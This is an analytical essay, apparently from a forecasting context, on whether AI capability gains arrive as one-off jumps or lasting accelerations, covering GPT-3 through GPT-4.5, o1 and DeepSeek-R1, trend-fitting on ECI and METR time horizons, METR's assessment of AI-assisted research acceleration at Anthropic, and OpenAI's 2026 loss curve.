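With GPT-3, OpenAI tested the effect of greatly scaling up a known method. The May 2020 paper has 31 authors. The model had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the usual formula takes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI didn't publish the length of the run, but Patterson and colleagues at Google later put it at about 15 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips.

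GPT-3 used roughly ten times the compute of T5, a large Google model released seven months earlier. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so GPT-3 was about ten months ahead of the trend. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, and most of its training text came from a public archive of the web. Several companies could have built it if they had been willing to spend the money.

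Researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 at first. The essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later by a strong believer in larger models, recalls "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains. Benchmark scores made that reaction reasonable. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8, while the best existing system scored 89. But developers had trained the leading system specifically for those tests, whereas GPT-3 was given only a few dozen examples in its prompt. The scores didn't show the more important result, which was that one model could attempt almost any task this way.

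Opinion changed within half a year, as people tried the model and a leading machine learning conference gave the paper a top award. By 2022, according to the same essay, several organisations had built their own versions and both of Google's main AI labs were prioritising scale. Some research topics nearly disappeared, including much of the work on automatically searching for better network designs, because a larger standard model did better.

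Gaps between public releases can overstate or understate a lead. The first publicly released models comparable to GPT-3 came about a year after it, including Jurassic-1 from the Israeli company AI21 Labs in August 2021. But DeepMind had caught up within about seven months. It trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in November and December 2020 and announced it in December 2021.

GPT-4 required a much larger organisation. OpenAI's technical report from March 2023 credits about 280 people, in teams for pretraining, vision, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and the length of the run, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training had cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. If compute had grown fivefold each year over the 34 months between the two models,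 GPT-4 would have used about 90 times as much, so its run was, if anything, slightly small for its date.

Users still experienced GPT-4 as a leap. It scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, up from around the bottom tenth for GPT-3.5. But Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. That fits steady progress better than a single exceptional training run.

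Rivals took longer to match GPT-4 than to match any of OpenAI's later models. Google's Gemini Ultra reached roughly the same level in February 2024 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March, eleven and twelve months after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its actual lead was about a year and a half. Rivals spent some of that time assembling large clusters and the teams to run them, which they would not have to do again for the next model.

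The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before GPT-4, redirected more effort than any frontier training run in this period. ChatGPT was a modestly improved version of a model OpenAI already offered, made with some inexpensive fine-tuning and given a convenient web page. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* had predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use such models directly, and a later note in the essay calls this its most important mistake. After the release, Google merged its two laboratories, set the new one to work on a competitor to ChatGPT, and dropped research on Gato, a general-purpose agent.

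### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

o1 was a large jump for a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2024. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the best score would have been about 134 by December. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7, nearly 9 points above that projection, which equals slightly more than a year of progress. Given the error bars on o1's score, the gain was about 0.9 to 1.2 years.

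OpenAI credits about 20 "foundational" contributors to o1 and well over a hundred others. The 20 could concentrate on RL because other teams had already built the base model, the training software and the cluster. OpenAI has not published how long the run took or how many chips it used.

The project had also been under way for at least a year. In May 2023, several people who later worked on o1 published a method for training a model to check each step of a mathematical argument. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal system called Q\*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, and OpenAI released o1-preview two months later. AI Futures Project dates the start of OpenAI's reasoning training to around 2023 or 2024. The evidence for the prototype comes from journalism and later reconstruction,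 not company documents, but the dates agree. OpenAI had been improving the system for ten months or more before the public saw what looked like a sudden change in September 2024.

DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, but scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions. On the broader ECI, no other company matched o1 until Google did at the end of March.

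DeepSeek almost certainly didn't start from zero in those ten weeks. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published the RL algorithm it later used for R1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model with comparable results on the same day as R1. These companies surely learned from OpenAI's demonstration which direction to pursue, but at least one of them already had the main tool. This suggests that the absence of o1 would have delayed reasoning models by months rather than years.

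R1 also became the standard example of a cheap breakthrough, after newspapers reported that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. The reports had confused several different costs:

| What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| RL and related training that turned V3 into R1 | about $0.3 million |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the base model | $5.6 million |
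| V3 including experiments, if its final run had the same share of costs as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai | $25–60 million |
| All of DeepSeek's servers | over $1 billion |

DeepSeek published the first two figures, both calculated at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek says in its V3 paper that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. The third row is a rough calculation based on the shares Denain and Wu estimated for other companies, which were between 10% and 23%. The last figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. DeepSeek uses some of those servers for customers or for work on other models, so R1 didn't cost a billion dollars, but a team with only $6 million could not have made it.

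DeepSeek's figure in the first row corresponds to about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of what V3's pretraining took, but Epoch AI's notes put R1's extra compute at nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. By either estimate, turning the base model into a reasoning model took much less compute than pretraining it. DeepSeek lists 18 core contributors to R1 and about 200 people in all, so its core team was about as small as OpenAI's. Both teams relied on a base model that a much larger group had built.

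### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was a very large training run, but it was not one of the most important models of the decade, so the size of a run does not decide its influence. It took hundreds of people and much of OpenAI's effort over about two years. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a public conversation between Altman and members of the team, quotes the company's convention that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. By that convention, GPT-4.5 would have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. This was still below the trend of fivefold annual growth, which would have multiplied GPT-4's compute by about 23 over the same period.

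OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a research preview and described it as more natural to talk to, with broader knowledge and fewer hallucinations. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports Altman's warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks", which proved correct. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer API. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now labels it as deprecated on its page *GPT-4.5 (Preview)* and recommends the much cheaper GPT-4.1.

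The run itself seems to have worked, since GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the trend for its date. The main reason for its small influence was timing. Two months earlier, o1 had scored higher on ECI with far less extra compute, so laboratories deciding what to do next could see that o1's approach gained more from extra compute.

OpenAI also charged developers $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, fifteen times as much as for GPT-4o. The price might have mattered less a year earlier, but small models had been improving quickly. Lee (2024) pointed out in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the company's previous top model on several benchmarks at a fifth of the price.

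OpenAI could have combined the two approaches by training GPT-4.5 to reason. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open models that RL works much better when a model has had more pretraining, so the combination might have been very strong. But Epoch AI notes that the necessary experiments are harder on a larger, newer model. OpenAI was also under pressure to ship soon, because Anthropic's models had been doing better at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI applied the reasoning training to a smaller model instead.

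Even before the release, people disagreed about what such runs showed. Lee recounts reports from Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large models. SemiAnalysis replied that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for the smaller Sonnet. Lee thought both accounts could be true. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best version of o1, so a company with a dramatically better large model would have found buyers at a high price.

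If SemiAnalysis was right, a large training run can matter a great deal even if its model never appears in any ranking, because smaller models improve by training on that model's output. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using GPT-4.5 this way. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much worse its later models would have been without GPT-4.5.

Opinion of pretraining changed in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than OpenAI's other base models of its time. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which was 14 months older. So OpenAI could train a base model of this quality by early 2025, but it had no flagship that combined one with extensive reasoning training until the following year. Pretraining had started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and newer models went well beyond GPT-4.5.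 Raschka took the figures as confirmation that pretraining had never hit a plateau, though he would still like to see the losses plotted against compute. Without that plot, nobody can tell whether GPT-4.5 improved less than it should have for its size.

The data may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks that is unlikely. If he is right, GPT-4.5 came too early, and people were wrong to take it as proof that scaling had ended.

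GPT-3 and the 2025 model both got a cool reception and had strengths that benchmarks didn't measure. In 2020, no cheaper method seemed likely to do what GPT-3 did, so everyone who wanted its abilities had to build something large. In 2025 there was a cheaper method, and developers had already used it to build a model that scored better. How much a run redirects the field seems to depend at least as much on the alternatives at the time as on the quality of the run.

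### Small teams and what they inherited

| System | People credited | Final run | Lead over earlier trend | Main inheritance | Time until others matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | 2 graphics cards, 5–6 days per network | 3–6 years | ImageNet, convolutional networks | 1 year |
| AlphaGo Zero | 17 | 3 or 40 days | None over DeepMind's own | Earlier AlphaGo programs | About 7 months, less exactly |
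| AlphaZero | 13 | 5,064 TPUs, about 9 hours for chess | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero | 17 months in chess |
| AlphaFold 2 | 34 | 128 TPU cores, 11 days | 1 year to many decades | Protein Data Bank | 7 months nearly, over a year fully |
| GPT-3 | 31 | About 10,000 chips, 15 days | About 10 months in compute | Transformer, web text | 7 months in private, about a year in public |
| GPT-4 | About 280 | Undisclosed | None in compute | GPT-3, larger clusters | 11–12 months |
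| o1 | About 20 foundational, many others | Undisclosed | About 1 year on ECI | OpenAI's base models | 3.5 months on ECI |
| GPT-4.5 | Hundreds | Undisclosed | Well ahead in loss, none on ECI | GPT-4, larger clusters | About 14 months in loss (by OpenAI's own GPT-5.5); o1 was already ahead on ECI |

Read literally, the second premise, that the jump comes from the run itself, fails in all eight cases, because each run was the last step of a project that had lasted months or years. If the premise is about the whole project, it holds better in some cases than in others. With AlexNet and AlphaFold 2, competitors had the same data and could have obtained enough hardware, yet they did much worse, so most of the credit for the timing belongs to the teams. GPT-3 and GPT-4 led largely because OpenAI was willing to pay for the compute earlier than others were. o1 falls in between, because it publicly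 introduced a method that several rivals were close to finding.

The times in the last column don't settle this, because nearly all of the followers had seen the original first. They show that these leads lasted from months to a year or two, and that publication shortened them. Among the language models, o1 had the shortest lead, but four models are too few to show that leads are shrinking.

The third premise, that a small team is enough, was plainly true in 2012, when three people with about $1,000 worth of graphics cards could train one of the largest convolutional networks in existence. Training GPT-4 cost at least 100,000 times as much, and no group of three could pay for a frontier training run now. Small teams had begun to depend on a company's hardware well before language models became large. DeepMind's 2017 papers had fewer than 20 authors each, but those teams worked for a company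 that could lend them 5,000 chips.

Small teams can still do some of the work, even though costs have risen. In the conversation about GPT-4.5, Altman asked how few people could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with what OpenAI knew by 2025. Alex Paino guessed five to ten. Daniel Selsam, another member of the team, added that knowing something is possible makes it much easier. A result that once took hundreds of people may therefore soon need only a handful, provided they have the cluster, the software and the notes. By then, however, the frontier will have moved on, and the small team will be repeating an earlier result.

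A small team's chance to be first now lies in developing new methods. The core groups behind o1 and R1 were each about the size of the AlphaGo Zero team. They could change the frontier because they added a cheap new stage to a model that others had already paid for. A small group outside the large companies can do part of this. Muon, for example, began in a contest run on eight chips and was later used to train large Chinese models. Such a group can also start from a published base model, such as DeepSeek-V3. But if its method works, companies with large clusters can apply it to better base models within months, and they will probably set the record.

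## How to tell a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration

It took two more ImageNet contests to show that AlexNet had started a faster trend. Forecasters want to know whether a new model has done the same sooner than that, when there are few or no later results. At that stage, a one-off jump, a steeper trend and a trend that keeps getting steeper can all fit the same scores.

### Why a few models can't settle it

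Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and then four models come out above the old trend line. Each score could be off by about three points either way, like ECI scores near the frontier. The excess could be a step of constant size, a steeper slope, or a curve that grows with the square of time. Choosing each to make the squared errors as small as possible gives:

| Months since the break | Measured points above old trend | Step | Steeper slope | Curve |
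|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 9 | 6 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 24 | not yet known | 6 | 17.5 | 39.5 |

All three projections stay within three points of every measured score. The slope fits best, but these scores don't rule out the step. The projections for month 24 differ widely, putting the frontier 5, 14 or 32 months ahead of the old trend. Waiting until month 18 would help distinguish the slope from the step, because by then the slope predicts 13 points and the step still predicts 6, a gap more than twice the likely error in a score.

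A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration are harder to tell apart in real data. Analysts usually plot only the models that set a record, and a lucky score is more likely to set one, so the latest record is more likely to be too high than too low. A trend with a break also has more adjustable parameters than a straight line, so it always fits past scores at least as well, and analysts often choose the date of the break after seeing the scores. Large training runs also tend to cluster, so a busy few months can look like acceleration.

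### Comparing curves by their predictions

One remedy is to judge a curve by scores that played no part in fitting it. In April 2026, Epoch AI did this for eight candidates. They included a straight line, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that steepen over time, up to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The eighth was a pair of separate lines:

score = a₁ + b₁t for models without reasoning

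score = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models

Only this pair of lines allows a sudden jump, which is the gap between them when reasoning models appeared. The ratio of their slopes, b₂/b₁, measures the acceleration.

For ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models from the following six months, and recorded the error. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. A flexible curve doesn't automatically do better on this test, because the bends that let it follow past scores closely can make its predictions much worse.

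Epoch AI ran the same test on METR's time horizon, on an index it built from mathematics benchmarks, and on one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three companies. To test each ranking of the curves, it left out one model or one stretch of data at a time and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

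The pair of lines predicted best across ECI, time horizon and mathematics combined, but several of the steepening curves did about as well on any single measure. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. The comparison is therefore good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether it will keep speeding up, because two straight lines and a hyperbola can look similar over three years of data and still give very different forecasts for the next three.

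The pair of lines also has an advantage over the other curves, because it was fitted with each model already labeled as reasoning or non-reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledges that this label covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies did more RL, let models use more compute when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The result doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

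WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and RL works best, so the acceleration may be smaller elsewhere.

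### One break, several sizes

Describing much the same ECI data differently gives a different estimate of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. When it instead separated reasoning models from non-reasoning models, the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

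The April date is odd, since the first reasoning models came out that September. A trend line that can bend but not jump probably has to start climbing early to pass through the middle of a sudden rise. The same problem affects the slope. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.2 in September 2024, o1 scored 142.3 in December, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 a year later. OpenAI gained about 13.5 points a year measured from o1-preview, but about 10 measured from o1. The analyst has to decide whether to count the seven points between o1-preview and o1 as part of the jump or the slope.

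METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted at the time that the doubling time since 2024 might be more like three to five months, but only six data points supported this. The post *METR Time Horizons* recounts that a later update with more models put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's November 2026 capability update gives about 3.6 months. The faster trend that METR tentatively identified has therefore lasted, but this measure shows no sign of a further acceleration.

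Critics question how much of this carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If such a gap stayed constant over time, the acceleration would still hold, because messy work would just be harder at every date. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted. This challenges the acceleration more directly, though four months is a short period from which to judge a trend.

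### Anthropic and the Mythos step

Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a family larger than Anthropic's Opus models, looked like a one-off jump. Anthropic had fitted a line to its earlier record-setting models on the AECI, its internal version of ECI, and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic had simply trained a bigger model.

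Whether there was a jump at all depends on the index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Mythos roughly on the trend ECI had followed since 2024. A company's internal index may include benchmarks that its own models do especially well on.

METR then got access to much better data. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed staff, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The records covered pretraining, RL, training compute and the scores of unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

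The unreleased models are important to this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. In that case, later models should have stayed about six points above the old trend line, but the unreleased models rose further and further above it. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold.

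According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not be surprised if the new rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, the new one could be between 20 and 45.

A single steeper line fits the scores, but so does a jump followed by a steeper line. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump alone no longer fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit quite well. If the faster slope doesn't start until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, it becomes 1.69 times as steep as the earlier one. A jump that explains some of the gain leaves less for the slope to explain, as in the OpenAI example.

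This difference affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. With a slope of 1.63, Anthropic wouldn't have crossed it yet.

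The internal models also add less information than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them, so dprkay suspects that the internal and public versions are different stages of the same pretrained models. If so, both versions would share any luck from pretraining. dprkay also thinks the error bars are wide enough that the apparent break could be noise that happens to match people's expectations.

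### What Anthropic removed

Lifland and colleagues report that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Readers can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

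METR's judgement is still worth taking seriously, partly because METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies do give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for confirmation. But the redacted evidence isn't decisive proof. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

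Some of the evidence that remains public supports other causes. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of those two thought it was the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that had nothing to do with AI, but Anthropic redacted it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### Did each company just speed up once?

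The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that has run since that year, responded to METR's assessment with an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. Almost all of the 2024 speedup in the ECI frontier came from OpenAI, which then held the frontier for a while. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and the change is visible in ECI scores even with internal models excluded. Each company sped up once, OpenAI when it scaled up RL for reasoning, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speedup shouldn't have the same cause.

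Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check:

| Company | Period | ECI points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | about 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 12.5 |
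| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | about 22 |

As nostalgebraist describes, OpenAI's rate rose in 2024 and then stayed about the same, while Anthropic's was steady until 2025 and then nearly doubled. Each figure compares two models, so an error in one score can change it a lot. GPT-3.5's true score, for instance, could be anywhere from 104 to 122. OpenAI's middle period also includes the jump at o1, which makes its acceleration look larger than it would from the change in slope alone.

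METR's finding about compute doesn't refute this explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL without increasing the total any faster. The timing is harder to explain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, well before Anthropic's rate changed. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have trained its early reasoning models with relatively little RL and scaled it up later. That is quite possible, and METR may have seen the figures that would settle this, but they aren't public.

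If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress will continue at about its new rate, but if METR is right, the rate should keep rising as better models help more with research. The scores up to October 2026 can't show which is right, because both predict a doubling over that period.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss is much larger. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. These are the published or reported values for the models discussed so far:

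| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| Newest models | late 2026 | below 0.8 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gives a range of about four to ten.

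OpenAI's choice of which models to release explains part of the sevenfold speedup. After GPT-4.5, it released a series of models with higher losses, which flattened the old trend and made the later fall look steeper. The model that reached about 0.76 seems to have come roughly twenty months after GPT-4.5. Between the two, the loss fell by about 0.07 a year, which is still three times the old rate.

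gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fuller version of this explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known internally as Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it had fixed the problem, it could apply all the saved-up research and its unused room for larger runs at once. GPT-6.2 followed Spud by an estimated five to six months. The largest runs take three or four, so there was time for another scale-up in between. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

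A backlog of postponed improvements is the most convincing explanation of the timing. A company that makes several delayed improvements together will produce this kind of sudden fall in loss, even if the research behind them progressed at an ordinary pace. Once the backlog runs out, which should be soon, the loss should fall more slowly again. One more large drop would still fit this explanation, since OpenAI may still have been catching up on compute in late 2026, but two or three more at the same pace would be difficult to explain this way.

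AI assistance could have contributed, though probably not much at the beginning. A new pretraining method has to go through experiments and a long training run before it appears in a finished model, which dprkay guesses takes three to six months. OpenAI would therefore have chosen most of the methods for a model finished in March 2026 in 2025 or earlier. By the autumn, better coding agents had been around long enough to make a difference. Lorica notes that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of AI-assisted improvements in training algorithms as early as 2027. If he thinks the burst is still to come, AI was probably not the main reason for the fall in 2026.

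### Could the break be an artefact?

Mowshowitz says Toby Ord's worry about the shape of OpenAI's curve could be justified, because OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

Even a small difference between tokenizers could distort the comparison, because loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher. Correcting for this would lower GPT-4o's loss from 0.904 to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and OpenAI's progress between the two models would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. The 5% is only an illustration, but an error of that size would mean that the old trend was steeper than it looks and the acceleration smaller.

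However, a tokenizer change in 2024 can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026. The small test sample can't easily explain it either, because every model is tested on the same text. An unusually easy or hard passage shifts all the losses in the same direction, so its effect mostly cancels out when one compares models. The choice of text is a more serious problem, because a base model will predict OpenAI's code better if its training data contain more code. Raschka mentions the share of code as something developers adjust, so some of the fall may reflect a greater focus on programming, with less improvement on other text.

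Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, helps show whether the acceleration is general or reflects OpenAI's own history. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

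This supports gw's explanation for most of the difference between the companies. OpenAI, which had neglected pretraining, had a sharp break, while Anthropic, which had kept improving it, had a mild one. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's break, we would expect a clear break at Anthropic too, since METR found that AI had a large effect on research there. gw's explanation doesn't account for the milder acceleration at both companies, which could have come from better methods, more compute or AI assistance.

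### Why ECI has no matching break

OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich give a possible reason in a METR note published on 5 December 2026. They think that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length or correct a mistake. A model can improve at this while its base model's loss barely changes. Models can write many tokens when they are tested for either index, so both indexes reflect this skill as well as prediction.

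OpenAI's history fits this pattern. Pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from longer answers. In 2026, pretraining contributed much more. For ECI to continue in a straight line, the gains from longer answers must have slowed at about the same time. The shift to pretraining could have caused that slowdown, because pretraining and RL share researchers and chips, and a company that puts more of them into pretraining has fewer left for RL.

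The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. dprkay suggests another reason: the index itself may tend towards straight lines. People design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and developers train models to do well on them. If so, a smooth ECI frontier is weaker evidence of steady progress than it appears.

The straight frontier is compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic. Anthropic's models were behind OpenAI's for much of 2025, so Anthropic could double its rate of improvement and still spend months catching up before the overall record rose faster. ECI also covers mostly released models, while METR's estimate depends partly on unreleased ones.

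### Data that would decide

OpenAI could most usefully add the chart Raschka has asked for, which would plot the same losses against training compute instead of dates. If all the models fell on one smooth curve, OpenAI would simply have gone back to training larger models. If the 2026 models fell below the curve set by the earlier ones, its methods would have improved, and the gap between them and the curve would show by how much. The chart couldn't show whether people or AI had found the better methods, so OpenAI would also have to publish when it discovered each major improvement and what role AI played.

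OpenAI could also settle the question of artefacts with little effort. It could report loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and repeat the measurement on ordinary prose, scientific papers and other companies' code.

Anthropic has not published how much compute it used for RL on each model. It could give these figures as multiples of the first model's amount, which would reveal less to competitors than absolute numbers. A sharp increase just before late 2025 would favour nostalgebraist's explanation, while a smooth increase throughout the period would count against it and make METR's more likely.

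Without such disclosures, outsiders will have to wait for more models. METR's estimate corresponds to about 29 AECI points a year. If Anthropic's rate is still close to that in late 2027, the acceleration will look like a single change, whatever caused it. A rate of 40 or more would be hard to explain by a late switch to RL. If the rate has dropped back to about 14, Mythos and its successors were a one-off gain spread over more than a year.

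## The arguments for and against a decisive jump

More data may show whether AI progress has permanently sped up, but data on past models can't rule out a much larger jump later. To judge how likely such a jump is, people look at how often other technologies have jumped and ask whether AI is different.

### How often other technologies have jumped

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues collected inventions that seemed to have caused sudden progress, partly by offering the public a reward for suggestions. They found usable data on 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and measured how many years ahead of its earlier trend each new record came.

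The researchers found 63 events that moved a trend more than ten years ahead of its previous pace. Ten of these each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate and clearly broke with the past trend. The other 53 were smaller, or belonged to trends too irregular to support a clear prediction. On average, a trend had one clear century-sized jump per thousand years, and such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Because the researchers had searched for jumps, they treat these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

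Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product than in trends that tracked roughly what a product was for. The sixteen trends of the first kind, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years. The six of the second kind, such as the cotton one person could clean in a day, averaged 0.3, and none had a century-sized jump. A broad capability index seems closer to the second kind. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

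Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductors by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and then rose by 5.7 a year. Grace made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking, but it suggests people who see a jump should expect more fast progress soon.

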